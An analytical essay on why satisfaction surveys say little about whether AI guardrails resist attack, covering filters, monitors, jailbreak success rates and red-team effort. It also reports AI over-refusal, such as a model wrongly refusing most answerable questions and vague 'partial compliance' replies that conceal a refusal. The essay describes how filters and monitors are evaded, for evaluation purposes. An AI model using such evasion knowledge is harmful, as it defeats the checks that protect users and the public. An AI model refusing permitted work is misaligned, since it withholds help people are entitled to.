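# Why satisfaction surveys mislead as evidence that an AI safety measure works

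## What AI guardrails are and what it means for one to work

A guardrail is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from producing or enabling a specified harm, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or a sexual conversation with a thirteen-year-old. Companies that run chatbots usually put several guardrails on the same product. When parents, customers or regulators ask whether these work, the evidence they get is usually a satisfaction survey or a test. A satisfaction survey asks people how pleased they are with a measure, how useful they find it or how safe it makes them feel. In a test, somebody tries to defeat the measure and records what happens. The results of both are reported as percentages, which makes them easy to confuse.

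### The main kinds of guardrail

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives as examples fine-tuning on sample refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the ones they rated well) and constitutional AI, in which written principles replace much of the human rating. These methods make the model more likely to refuse but don't guarantee that it will. The Forum calls it an open question whether they can reliably make models robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes one reason for doubt, which is that some researchers have found chatbots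 more likely to take harmful actions in languages that make up little of their training data.

Filters are separate programs placed around the model, and many are language models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines an input guardrail as a classifier that labels a user's query safe or unsafe, and an output guardrail as one that judges the response in light of the query. The paper uses "guardrail" only for these external filters, though the wider sense of the word also includes refusal training. The developer Anthropic trains its filters on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution" of plain-language rules. Under those rules, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's Claude models should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. A filter can flag a request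 without causing a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up a less capable model to answer flagged requests and notified the user when this happened.

Monitors check a running system for signs of trouble, sometimes across many exchanges. They may cover a user's pattern of requests, the model's internal computations, or its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. The consequence may come later, as a log entry, a closed account or a shutdown. The distinction between monitors and filters is blurry. Anthropic's newer classifiers begin with a mathematical check on the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. For Fable 5 the company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, which a check on a single exchange could miss.

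The last kind of guardrail is a control that a user or parent sets. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a typical set for ChatGPT. A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and once the teenager accepts, the teenager's account gets less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can also set quiet hours or switch off voice, memory and image generation. If automated detection finds signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. Someone at home has to turn these controls on, and the parent who judges them is usually not the person whose chats they restrict. OpenAI acknowledges that guardrails "can be bypassed if someone is intentionally trying to get around them."

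### What "it works" leaves out

To be checkable, a claim that a guardrail works must specify which harm it prevents, whom it protects, which attackers are considered, how often it succeeds, and how many legitimate requests it refuses. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to start by rewriting their policies as requirements. For example, the policy "Users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" becomes the requirement "Safeguards must prevent users from being able to use the model for cyberattacks." Unlike the policy, the requirement can be tested, because a safeguard can fail to meet it. The institute also wants developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they make. Security engineers call this a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have.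 A bored fifteen-year-old and a state weapons program need separate threat models because a guardrail can be adequate against the fifteen-year-old while barely slowing the weapons program.

The Fable 5 announcement comes fairly close to a complete claim. Anthropic named the harms (chiefly cyberattacks and dangerous biology) and the attackers it expected, including well-resourced actors seeking help with risky biological research and people who could profit from cyberattacks. It reported that outside testers in a bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails are meant to prevent, and a universal one is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic added that the UK institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief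 initial test. As for the burden on users, the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions.

A chart in the same announcement shows the filters stopping Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. According to the caption, nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so the chart is good evidence of how the filters handle people who ask plainly, but almost none of how they handle people who try to evade them.

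A claim that a guardrail works should also cover over-blocking, the refusing or filtering of legitimate requests, because a chatbot could otherwise achieve perfect protection by answering nothing. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign but that the company chose to block anyway. In August it narrowed that margin, and biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the company said it had "improved" its safeguards, meaning that users were less likely to trigger them, and that this answered a major complaint from developers. Anthropic did check that the new biology filter would still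 generally fire on harmful and dual-use research content. But the 85 percent figure measures over-blocking, and how hard the revised filter is to defeat has to be measured separately.

### Counting the two kinds of error

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a school runs a homework chatbot with a filter that should block instructions for making explosives and let everything else through. A tester sends the chatbot 1,000 ordinary pupil requests and 100 hostile ones written to extract the forbidden instructions.

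| Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 20 (false positives) | 980 |
| 100 hostile | 70 | 30 (false negatives) |

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it misses. In this example, the false positive rate is 2 percent and the false negative rate is 30 percent. The tester red-teamed the chatbot by playing the part of an attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past a guardrail under stated test conditions. It is also 30 percent here if all 30 answers contained usable instructions.

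The vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter handled 95 percent of requests correctly (1,050 out of 1,100). Without the filter, a model that answered every request would still have handled 91 percent correctly, because most of the requests were harmless.

In real use, hostile requests would presumably be much rarer than one in eleven. Suppose they are one in a thousand. Out of a million requests, the filter then blocks 700 hostile ones and 19,980 ordinary ones, so about 97 percent of the blocked requests come from pupils who did nothing wrong. Most complaints about the filter will come from these pupils, who have good reason to complain.

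An attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries, because attackers can try again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates often measure the share of an attacker's goals that were met, and count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeded. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. At 30 percent a try, an attacker would get past the homework filter at least once in ten independent tries about 97 percent of the time.

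Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports a real test like the one in the invented table. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, tested three unnamed cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. It finished the test before March 10, 2025, so the results describe older systems. It used 1,000 benign prompts and 123 malicious ones that had already worked as jailbreaks. Platform 3's input filter blocked 114 of the malicious prompts but also 131 of the benign ones. Of those 131, 95 were math questions, so the filter would be a poor choice for homework help.

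On benign prompts, Platform 1 blocked one question, while Platform 2 blocked six questions and two answers. Hardly any ordinary user would notice that difference, but on the 123 malicious prompts, Platform 1's input filter missed 58, about five times as many as the 11 that Platform 2's missed. Not every miss led to harm, because the underlying model often refused on its own. The test also doesn't show what a determined attacker could do, because it used a fixed list of prompts and nobody rewrote the blocked ones to get past the filter.

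### Accidents and attackers

A chatbot can cause harm by accident, as when a pupil asks an innocent chemistry question and it volunteers a dangerous procedure, or because someone deliberately worked to bring the harm about. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces these two concerns to separate professional traditions, with safety engineers mostly studying accidents and security engineers mostly studying adversaries. The traditions also reason differently about probability. Accident rates are fairly stable, so a large enough sample of past use gives a decent estimate of them, but an attacker looks for the weak point and returns to it. In the paper's example, a fault that ordinary use would trigger one time in a million may be one that an attacker can exploit every time. If a school's chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day, pupils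 will trigger such a fault about once in a hundred days, while someone who knows about it can exploit it repeatedly in a single afternoon.

A measure can therefore do well against accidents and badly against misuse, and Qi and colleagues think this describes refusal training and filters as of 2024. They object to critics who treat every successful jailbreak as proof that the guardrail was worthless, since it may still have reduced accidental harm substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that deployment-time monitoring and filtering prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are imperfect, especially under attacks optimized to make them fail.

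Critics have also argued that jailbreaks hardly matter, because the bomb-making advice that a jailbroken model gives is naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues agreed that the hazard was moderate at the time but replied that models would become more capable. Models have since become more capable, and by August 2026 Anthropic had found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology significant help unavailable anywhere else.

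Some cases fall between accident and attack. Some people test a chatbot's limits out of curiosity or for fun, as several students in a class of bored teenagers will.

### Three quantities under one word

Someone who says a guardrail works may mean any of three things. Felt safety is how safe people say they are, whatever their actual protection. Performance in ordinary use is how often the guardrail prevents the harm, and how often it gets in the way, when nobody is trying to defeat it. Measured robustness is how well the guardrail prevents the harm when testers try to defeat it, reported with their methods and effort.

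Few guardrails are unbreakable, so the practical difference between them is how much work an attacker must do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had red-teamers attack two of Anthropic's filter systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against the older system, the red-teamers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These took an average of 27 hours by the red-teamers' own count. Against the newer system they found only one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. One case is weak evidence for comparing the two systems, but hours of skilled work are the right sort of unit for measuring how well a guardrail resists attack.

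In any pair of these quantities, one can change while the other does not. Suppose the school puts a "Protected" badge on its chatbot and parents find it reassuring. The vendor then adds a feature that attaches encyclopedia passages to every question. In a similar experiment, She and colleagues tested five guardrail models with 6,795 harmful queries. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text, which was not written to deceive a filter, changed the input verdict in about 11 percent of cases on average, and 72 percent of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. At the school, performance in ordinary use would drop, but felt safety would stay the same because the badge would still be on the page.

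A filter's ordinary performance can be good even when its robustness is poor. For example, it might block every plainly worded request for explosives but miss the same request in a language that was rare in its training data. Felt safety can also stay the same while robustness falls. If the school moved from Unit 42's Platform 2 to its Platform 1, the share of known jailbreaks getting past the input filter would rise from 9 percent to 47 percent, but pupils and parents would notice almost nothing, except perhaps that the chatbot had become slightly less annoying.

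Suppose, then, that 94 percent of users approve of a measure. What has anyone learned about whether it works?

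## What satisfaction surveys measure and what they are good for

The meaning of a 94 percent approval rating depends first on the question people answered. A parent can reasonably call a chatbot's filter useful and still not feel safe leaving a child alone with the chatbot.

### Satisfaction, usefulness, felt safety and trust

For the school chatbot, a survey of parents might include these questions:

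| Attitude | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Overall, how satisfied are you with the chatbot's filter? |
| Perceived usefulness | Do you agree that the filter makes it easier to supervise homework? |
| Felt safety | How safe do you feel when your child uses the chatbot alone? |
| Trust | Do you agree that you can depend on the chatbot to keep harmful content away from your child? |

Satisfaction is how pleased someone is with a product, and it depends heavily on what they expected. Perceived usefulness is how much people say a tool helps them. Davis (1989) developed the standard measure of it in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* to predict whether people would accept new software. Respondents rate six statements, reproduced in Sauro's *Measuring Usefulness*, such as "Using [this product] would improve my job performance."

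Davis tried the scale on 152 users of four programs. Scores correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use it in future (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). These high correlations explain why the scale caught on, but they link self-reports about usefulness to self-reports about use, and don't measure whether the software improved anyone's work. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) reviews later versions of the theory, which added social influences on perceived usefulness, such as the opinions of people who matter to the user. On that account, a parent may rate a control as useful partly because other parents recommend it.

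The scale also fits guardrails awkwardly. Unlike a word processor, which helps the person using it, a refusal stops that person from doing something. With a parental control, the "job" is supervising a child, and parents can judge some of that well, such as whether the quiet hours start on time. But few will have seen what the filter does when a teenager presents a sexual roleplay as a scene for drama class.

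Felt safety and trust are closely related, but trust involves relying on something. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help its users in uncertain situations. The paper warns that reported trust can be a poor measure of a system's trustworthiness because users may misjudge it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, likewise says that researchers who use only questionnaires, or only observe how much people rely on a system, remain uncertain whether it deserves their trust.

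Even as measures of attitude, many of these questionnaires are rough. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, looked at 43 studies of how fair people think AI systems are and found that 19 used a single question. They also piloted two established scales on 122 people. They discarded the AI literacy scale because it performed so badly. The trust scale was supposed to measure four separate components, but they could find only three.

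### From rating scale to headline

Suppose the school's vendor asks 1,000 parents how helpful they find the filter. Of these, 200 answer "very helpful," 540 "somewhat helpful," 180 "not very helpful" and 80 "not at all helpful." The vendor adds the first two groups together and announces that 74 percent of parents find the filter helpful. The figure is correct, but 540 of those 740 parents found the filter only somewhat helpful. The vendor would have announced the same figure if 700 parents had answered "very helpful" and 40 "somewhat helpful."

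The answer options also affect the result. Parents who have never noticed the filter doing anything still have to pick one of the four answers, and "somewhat helpful" is a polite choice. Suppose 300 of the 540 parents who chose it would have chosen "don't know" if the vendor had offered it. The headline figure would then fall to 44 percent, or 63 percent if the vendor left the "don't know" answers out of the total. These figures all describe the same parents and the same filter, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the question wording, the full spread of answers and the number of people asked.

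### Who thinks chatbots are safe

*Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 123 American adults, most of whom used chatbots more than once a week. Respondents rated on five-point scales how much they trusted chatbots, how fair chatbots were and how likely various bad outputs were. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike.

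The researchers found that people held several distinct opinions about chatbot safety. Perceived risk split into discrimination, offensive language, and unhelpful or false information. On a scale where 5 means "very likely," offensive language averaged 1.69 and unhelpful or false information averaged 2.86. Trust also split into three parts, with averages close to the midpoint, while politeness, which the researchers counted as part of fairness, got the highest average, 3.88. A single question about how safe a chatbot is would not separate these opinions. But many of the answers were correlated. People who thought chatbots were fair and honest also tended to think chatbots would do their best to help (a correlation of 0.75), so some of what the survey measured may be a general liking for chatbots.

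A second analysis sorted the respondents into three groups. The 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" had low trust and saw the most risk, and the 44 "Confident Adopters" had high trust and saw the least. The 42 "Cautious Trusters" trusted chatbots about as much as the Confident Adopters did but saw more risk, so high trust doesn't always mean expecting nothing to go wrong. All 44 Confident Adopters gave the lowest possible rating to every question about offensive language, including one about outputs that encourage violence or self-harm.

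The groups differed most clearly in how often they used chatbots. Three quarters of the Confident Adopters used them more than once a week, compared with 41 percent of the Hesitant Skeptics. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether use builds trust or trusting people use chatbots more, and the researchers describe their study as exploratory. But either explanation makes changes in such scores over time hard to interpret. On the reliability part of the trust scale, Hesitant Skeptics averaged 2.24 and Confident Adopters 3.19. If a product's users went from an even mix of the two groups to one skeptic for every three adopters, the average would rise from about 2.7 to about 2.95 without any change to the product.

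Tolsdorf and colleagues left malicious uses out of their risk questions, reasoning that such risks fall outside an individual's own interactions with a chatbot. That was sensible for a study of perceptions. A vendor who asks users about resistance to attack has the same problem, because most users have never seen an attack.

Looking for problems may not make users better judges of a chatbot. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to use a tool for probing a chatbot and flagging problematic answers. Over 551 conversations, participants frequently failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose overall, whether or not they had found any problems. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*,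 an account of the same research, users took a professional tone, quick responses and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability.

Warnings may do little to correct this. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts people to possible problems while they chat, such as a statement that is likely false. Participants' overall trust in chatbots went from 3.27 to 3.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

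### What pushes the scores up

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. All ten fairness statements in the 2025 chatbot survey were favorable, such as "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots are fair," so acquiescence would have raised the fairness scores. Of the three kinds of trust statement, the unfavorable kind, such as "I believe that there could be negative consequences when using AI chatbots," produced the lowest trust scores. Acquiescence would cause this pattern, but people may also have believed, correctly, that there could be negative consequences. Mixing favorable and unfavorable statements helps, as does asking "how safe or unsafe" instead of "do you agree that it is safe."

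Descriptions that come before the question can also lead people, and researchers sometimes use them on purpose. For *Trust-UBA* (2020), a collection of recordings for studying trust in speech, experimenters told participants that earlier users had given a voice assistant either 4.9 or 1.4 stars out of 5. They wanted to push participants toward trusting or distrusting the assistant, and relied on the fact that people's judgments tend to shift toward the first information they receive. A vendor that opens a questionnaire with a paragraph about its "industry-leading protections" is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to.

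Companies commission many of the surveys that they later cite, as Meta did with Ipsos's surveys of parents. A sponsor can influence the wording, the sample and the choice of which results to publish without falsifying any answers. A hired polling firm may still do careful work, so sponsorship alone isn't a reason to dismiss the results, but it is a reason to ask for the full questionnaire, including the questions whose answers were left out of the press release.

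The bias that probably matters most for guardrails comes from surveying only the people who still use the product. Suppose 1,000 families start using the school chatbot and 400 stop, many of them because the filter kept blocking math homework. Of the 600 who remain, 480 are satisfied, so the vendor reports 80 percent satisfaction. If only 40 of the 400 who left would have said they were satisfied, the figure for all the families is 52 percent. A worse filter could score higher by driving away more of the people it annoyed. The vendor can fix much of this by surveying everyone who ever had an account, but people who have left are harder to reach and have less reason to answer.

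### How people rate a refusal

These biases all concern how well a survey captures opinion. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what affects people's opinions when a guardrail intervenes. In it, 480 people each rated eight exchanges with chatbots, giving 3,840 ratings. Each exchange came with a role. In one example, a participant asks a chatbot for classic jokes, using the same words either as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or as someone who wants to rework the jokes to offend particular groups.

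The researchers had generated the chatbot's response in advance, and it took one of five forms: full compliance, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that suggested a safer topic, or "partial compliance." A partially compliant response was deliberately vague. It gave general information that nobody could act on and didn't say that the chatbot was refusing. Participants then rated the response on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and several other reactions.

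The assigned motive by itself had a negligible effect on the ratings. Whether the response matched participants' expectations mattered most, and the form of the response also made a large difference. Participants preferred full compliance even when playing someone with malicious aims. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The form of the response affected even what participants considered ethically appropriate, after the researchers accounted for motive.

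So a company could raise satisfaction considerably by rewording its refusals while blocking the same requests. Zheng and colleagues recommend this, and it would be an improvement for users, but the higher ratings wouldn't be evidence of better protection. People are also least likely to recognize the best-liked refusal as a refusal, so it's doubtful that a high rating reflects any judgment of the guardrail.

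Participants in the study were playing assigned roles, and the researchers couldn't verify that they stayed in them. Someone pretending to want offensive jokes for a few minutes may not react like someone who really wants them. The researchers also screened every response to ensure that none was harmful, so the experiment has no measure of protection to compare with the ratings. The preference for explanations and alternatives may also not be universal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier user studies as generally finding this preference, while *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) calls the findings on refusals mixed.

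Participants in malicious roles also reacted more negatively to refusals than participants in benign roles did. If real attackers react the same way, a guardrail that correctly blocks them will get some of its worst ratings from them, which is a problem for anyone who treats satisfaction as a measure of safety.

### What surveys do well

Satisfaction surveys are still useful because ordinary users are the best available source of information about how a guardrail burdens them. A safety team that ignores these users will miss serious faults.

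Over-blocking is the clearest case of a problem that satisfaction surveys can reveal. A company's logs show that a filter blocked a request, but often not whether the person had a good reason for making it, which the user knows. Laboratory measures of safety can miss the problem if they count only one kind of error. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites a benchmark in which the model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of invented facts among the questions it attempted in one task, but wrongly refused about 57 percent of the questions it could have answered. A ranking by invented facts alone would put this model first, though its users would quickly complain about the refusals.

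Open-ended questions and interviews can reveal more than ratings. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how users and mental health professionals experience refusals in conversations about mental health, where a refusal that complies with policy may still upset someone looking for support. Complaints can also lead to better engineering. *Safe responses matter* (2026) traces over-blocking in models that handle both text and images to filters that judge a request without considering what the model would answer. The paper describes a filter that checks the answer, and reports that it blocks fewer legitimate requests without becoming worse at detecting attacks. Users could have pointed out the over-blocking, but it took a test to show that the new filter detects attacks as well as before.

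Surveys are also good at finding confusing controls. Davis's questionnaire has a second set of six statements, about ease of use, including whether learning to operate the product would be easy. If parents give a control low marks on these statements, many of them have probably set it up wrongly or not at all. A short task could check this, such as asking 20 parents to switch off image generation and counting how many succeed.

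Surveys can also warn a company that people will switch a measure off. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. It concludes that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, both for themselves and for the organization, and will put up with only so much. The paper calls this limit the compliance budget and argues that managers should treat it like a financial one. Every extra password rule uses up some of it, and once it runs out, people start ignoring rules, including the important ones. A later study, *Comply or die is dead*, interviewed 126 employees and found that security rules clashed with getting work done. Both studies interviewed people about workplace rules, so applying the findings to parents and chatbots is an extrapolation, but it seems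 a reasonable one.

The consequence for protection is easy to calculate. Suppose the school can offer families one of two optional filters. The strict filter stops 95 percent of harmful content but blocks so much homework that half the families turn it off. The milder one stops 70 percent, and every family keeps it on. If harmful content is spread evenly across families, then

- the strict filter stops 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 percent of it overall;
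- the milder filter stops 0.70 × 1 = 70 percent.

The strict filter would do as well as the milder one only if about 74 percent of families kept it on. If a survey had revealed the annoyance before launch, the school would therefore have learned something important about safety that a laboratory test of the two filters would have missed.

Harm may not be evenly spread. In *Safety Nudges*, conversations about physical health made up less than 6 percent of the sample, but the tool flagged 68.8 percent of the chatbot's and users' turns in them as potentially risky. If the families who switch off the strict filter account for 80 percent of the harmful content, the filter stops only 19 percent of the total. The school would need to know which families switch it off, as well as how many.

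This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers. It works for families because they can choose whether to use a filter, and more of them will accept one they find agreeable. An attacker who had the choice would turn both filters off, however pleasant they were. If a filter runs on the company's servers and nobody can turn it off, its popularity doesn't affect its coverage of attackers. Its measured robustness is then what matters, and the 95 and 70 percent in the example apply only to content that reaches ordinary families.

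### Asking people what happened to them

Some surveys measure outcomes. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of residents whether they have been victims of particular crimes in the past six months, so it includes crimes that nobody reported to the police. Meta ran a similar internal survey on Instagram, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked users whether they had encountered specific harms, such as bullying or unwanted sexual advances, in the previous seven days. A teenager who answers "Did anyone send you an unwanted sexual message this week?" is reporting an event, which is much closer to evidence about protection than an answer to "How safe do you feel on Instagram?" would be.

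People can also report on their own conduct. Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked 3,270 British adults what they do with AI chatbots, including whether they had tried to jailbreak them. About a third reported risky behavior that could enable attacks. Such answers are useful for building a threat model because they give some idea of how common each behavior is among ordinary users.

With a good comparison group, a survey of experiences can test a guardrail. Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 teenagers to two equal groups and turns on a new message filter for one group. After a week, 90 teenagers without the filter and 60 with it report receiving an unwanted sexual message. That would be decent evidence that the filter reduces such messages by roughly a third under current conditions. Random assignment matters because parents who choose to turn on a filter may also supervise their children more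 closely.

Reports of experience also have weaknesses. People forget events, misdate them or prefer not to mention them, and a child may not recognize grooming as it happens. People also can't report harm they can't connect to the product. If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital, the patients won't know that a chatbot was involved, and they may not be among its users. Waiting for victims' reports is no way to evaluate a guardrail against the rarest and worst harms, such as those from a weapon of mass destruction.

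Complaints can reveal problems without an elaborate study. Developers who objected to Fable 5's safeguards had noticed a real drawback, and Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. Complaints can also expose missed harms. If a parent sends the school a transcript in which its chatbot has a sexual conversation with a thirteen-year-old, the guardrail has failed at least once, however high its average rating. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because the filter may be working, or nobody may have noticed it failing. Teenagers who get around the filter and attackers who get what they want have little reason to report it.

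## Why users' satisfaction says little about resistance to attack

Suppose 94 percent of the parents at the school approve of the chatbot's filter. This would be evidence that the filter resists attack if robust filters usually got higher approval than weak ones. There are four reasons to doubt that they do:

1. Users rarely find out whether a guardrail stopped an attack or missed one.
2. The people who answer the survey are not the people the guardrail has to stop.
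3. Serious failures are rare, so most respondents have never met one.
4. Satisfaction depends heavily on how courteous and lenient a chatbot is, and both can change while protection stays the same or gets worse.

If the first three premises are true, a robust guardrail and a weak one should get about the same ratings. If the fourth is also true, the weak one may even get better ratings. But each premise has exceptions, so the argument is much stronger for some guardrails than for others.

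### Users can't check the quality

Some products have a quality that buyers can't judge even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and experience goods such as wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples of credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a garage replaces brake shoes that had years left in them, the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. The driver therefore can't tell from how the car brakes whether the repair was needed. A bad outcome can be equally uninformative. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last checkup may later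 start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

Resistance to attack is hard to judge for both of these reasons. If nobody attacks the school's filter this term, parents won't be able to tell whether it is robust or weak. If somebody jailbreaks the chatbot, the other families' chats will look normal. And if parents hear about the jailbreak, they still won't know whether it took five minutes or 100 hours, which is most of what they need to know to judge the filter.

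Parents can judge other qualities of the same filter from experience, such as how often it blocks math homework, and their ratings will mostly reflect those. Long experience of ordinary use is a poor guide to how well the filter resists attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that adding jailbreaks to a set of direct requests substantially changed the safety rankings of the models it tested.

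The Cambridge computer scientist Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that buyers' ignorance can also affect which products survive. In an example he borrowed from economics, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will pay about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are on offer, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thought the same mechanism helped explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore later wrote, more cautiously, that many software markets have aspects of such a market. If he was even partly right, a security product isn't shown to be secure by having many customers who are content with it.

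The used-car model assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security and suggests that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. That would change the economics, but it wouldn't rescue the survey, because customers would then be rating a quality that nobody had measured. (AI developers that test their own guardrails today presumably know more about them than their customers do, so Anderson's assumption may fit this market better than it fitted the one in 2010.)

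Ratings help with some credence goods, which is a more serious problem for the first premise. In a field experiment on repairs, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) found that checking online ratings helped customers find sellers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. So customers as a group can know something about a quality that no single customer can verify.

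This probably applies only partly to guardrails. People who need repairs can compare prices, ask a second shop and see whether the fault comes back. A shop that cheats will usually cheat many customers, so the weak evidence from each adds up. But other users usually see no sign of a jailbreak. Ratings might still reflect a company's general competence. A vendor whose filter is full of obvious bugs may well have been careless about attacks too, so satisfaction deserves a little weight.

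### The attackers aren't in the sample

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 20 are attackers, and the company surveys a random sample of 2,000. Each attacker has a 2 percent chance of being surveyed, so the sample contains 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 attackers on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

If one attacker answers the survey, the result changes by at most 0.05 percentage points. Even if all 20 attackers answered, it would change by at most one point, and a measure that worked could lower the satisfaction score because the attackers it blocked would be unhappy.

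The survey may also miss the people whom the guardrail protects. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 on software that stops attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, almost all the benefits of a filter that blocks nerve-agent recipes go to people who aren't using the chatbot, while the people who fill in the questionnaire experience its drawbacks, such as a refused chemistry question. A user could reasonably rate such a filter as useless to them even if it worked perfectly.

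But attackers aren't always this rare. Grosse and Ebert's survey of British adults suggests that mild forms of misbehavior are common. If 300 of a school's 1,500 pupils have tried to get around the homework filter for fun, a random sample of 200 pupils will include about 40 of them. Those pupils also know better than anyone else at the school whether the filter can be bypassed.

The second premise is therefore weak for guardrails against casual misuse, and a school has good reason to survey its pupils. But asking whether they are satisfied wouldn't show whether the filter works, because a pupil who got past it in two minutes may well be "very satisfied" with the chatbot. The school should instead ask whether pupils have tried to get past the filter, whether they succeeded and how long it took. Pupils are unlikely to answer honestly unless the survey is anonymous. The sampling problem remains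 for guardrails against skilled and well-funded attackers, because there are few such people and they don't answer surveys candidly.

### Few respondents have met a serious failure

Serious problems can be rare in a popular product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave the user with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect the user's own values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This figure is only a rough guide, because the classifiers made mistakes and the problems they looked for arise in ordinary use, not from attacks. Harms that require somebody to defeat a guardrail first could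 easily be rarer.

A satisfaction survey can miss a large difference in how often a guardrail fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious failure harms one user in 10,000 each year if the guardrail is robust and five in 10,000 if it is weak. A random sample of 2,000 users would include an average of 0.2 harmed users in the first case and one in the second. Suppose also that 90 percent of users would otherwise be satisfied, and that every harmed user goes from satisfied to dissatisfied. Satisfaction would then be 0.04 percentage points lower with the weak guardrail. The survey's margin of error would be about 1.3 points either way, more than 30 times the difference.

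A company with many millions of users might reply that it can survey far more than 2,000 of them. This is a fair objection to the third premise. It also applies to the arithmetic about attackers, because a large enough sample will contain plenty of both attackers and victims. Detecting a difference of 0.04 points reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take nearly nine million respondents for each guardrail, but a large chatbot company could collect that many ratings with a thumbs-up button.

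A huge sample reduces only random error. Slightly different questionnaire wording, a new app design or a friendlier refusal message could easily change satisfaction by a full point, which is 25 times the difference the company is looking for. The company would know the satisfaction rate very precisely but not whether the guardrail caused the change.

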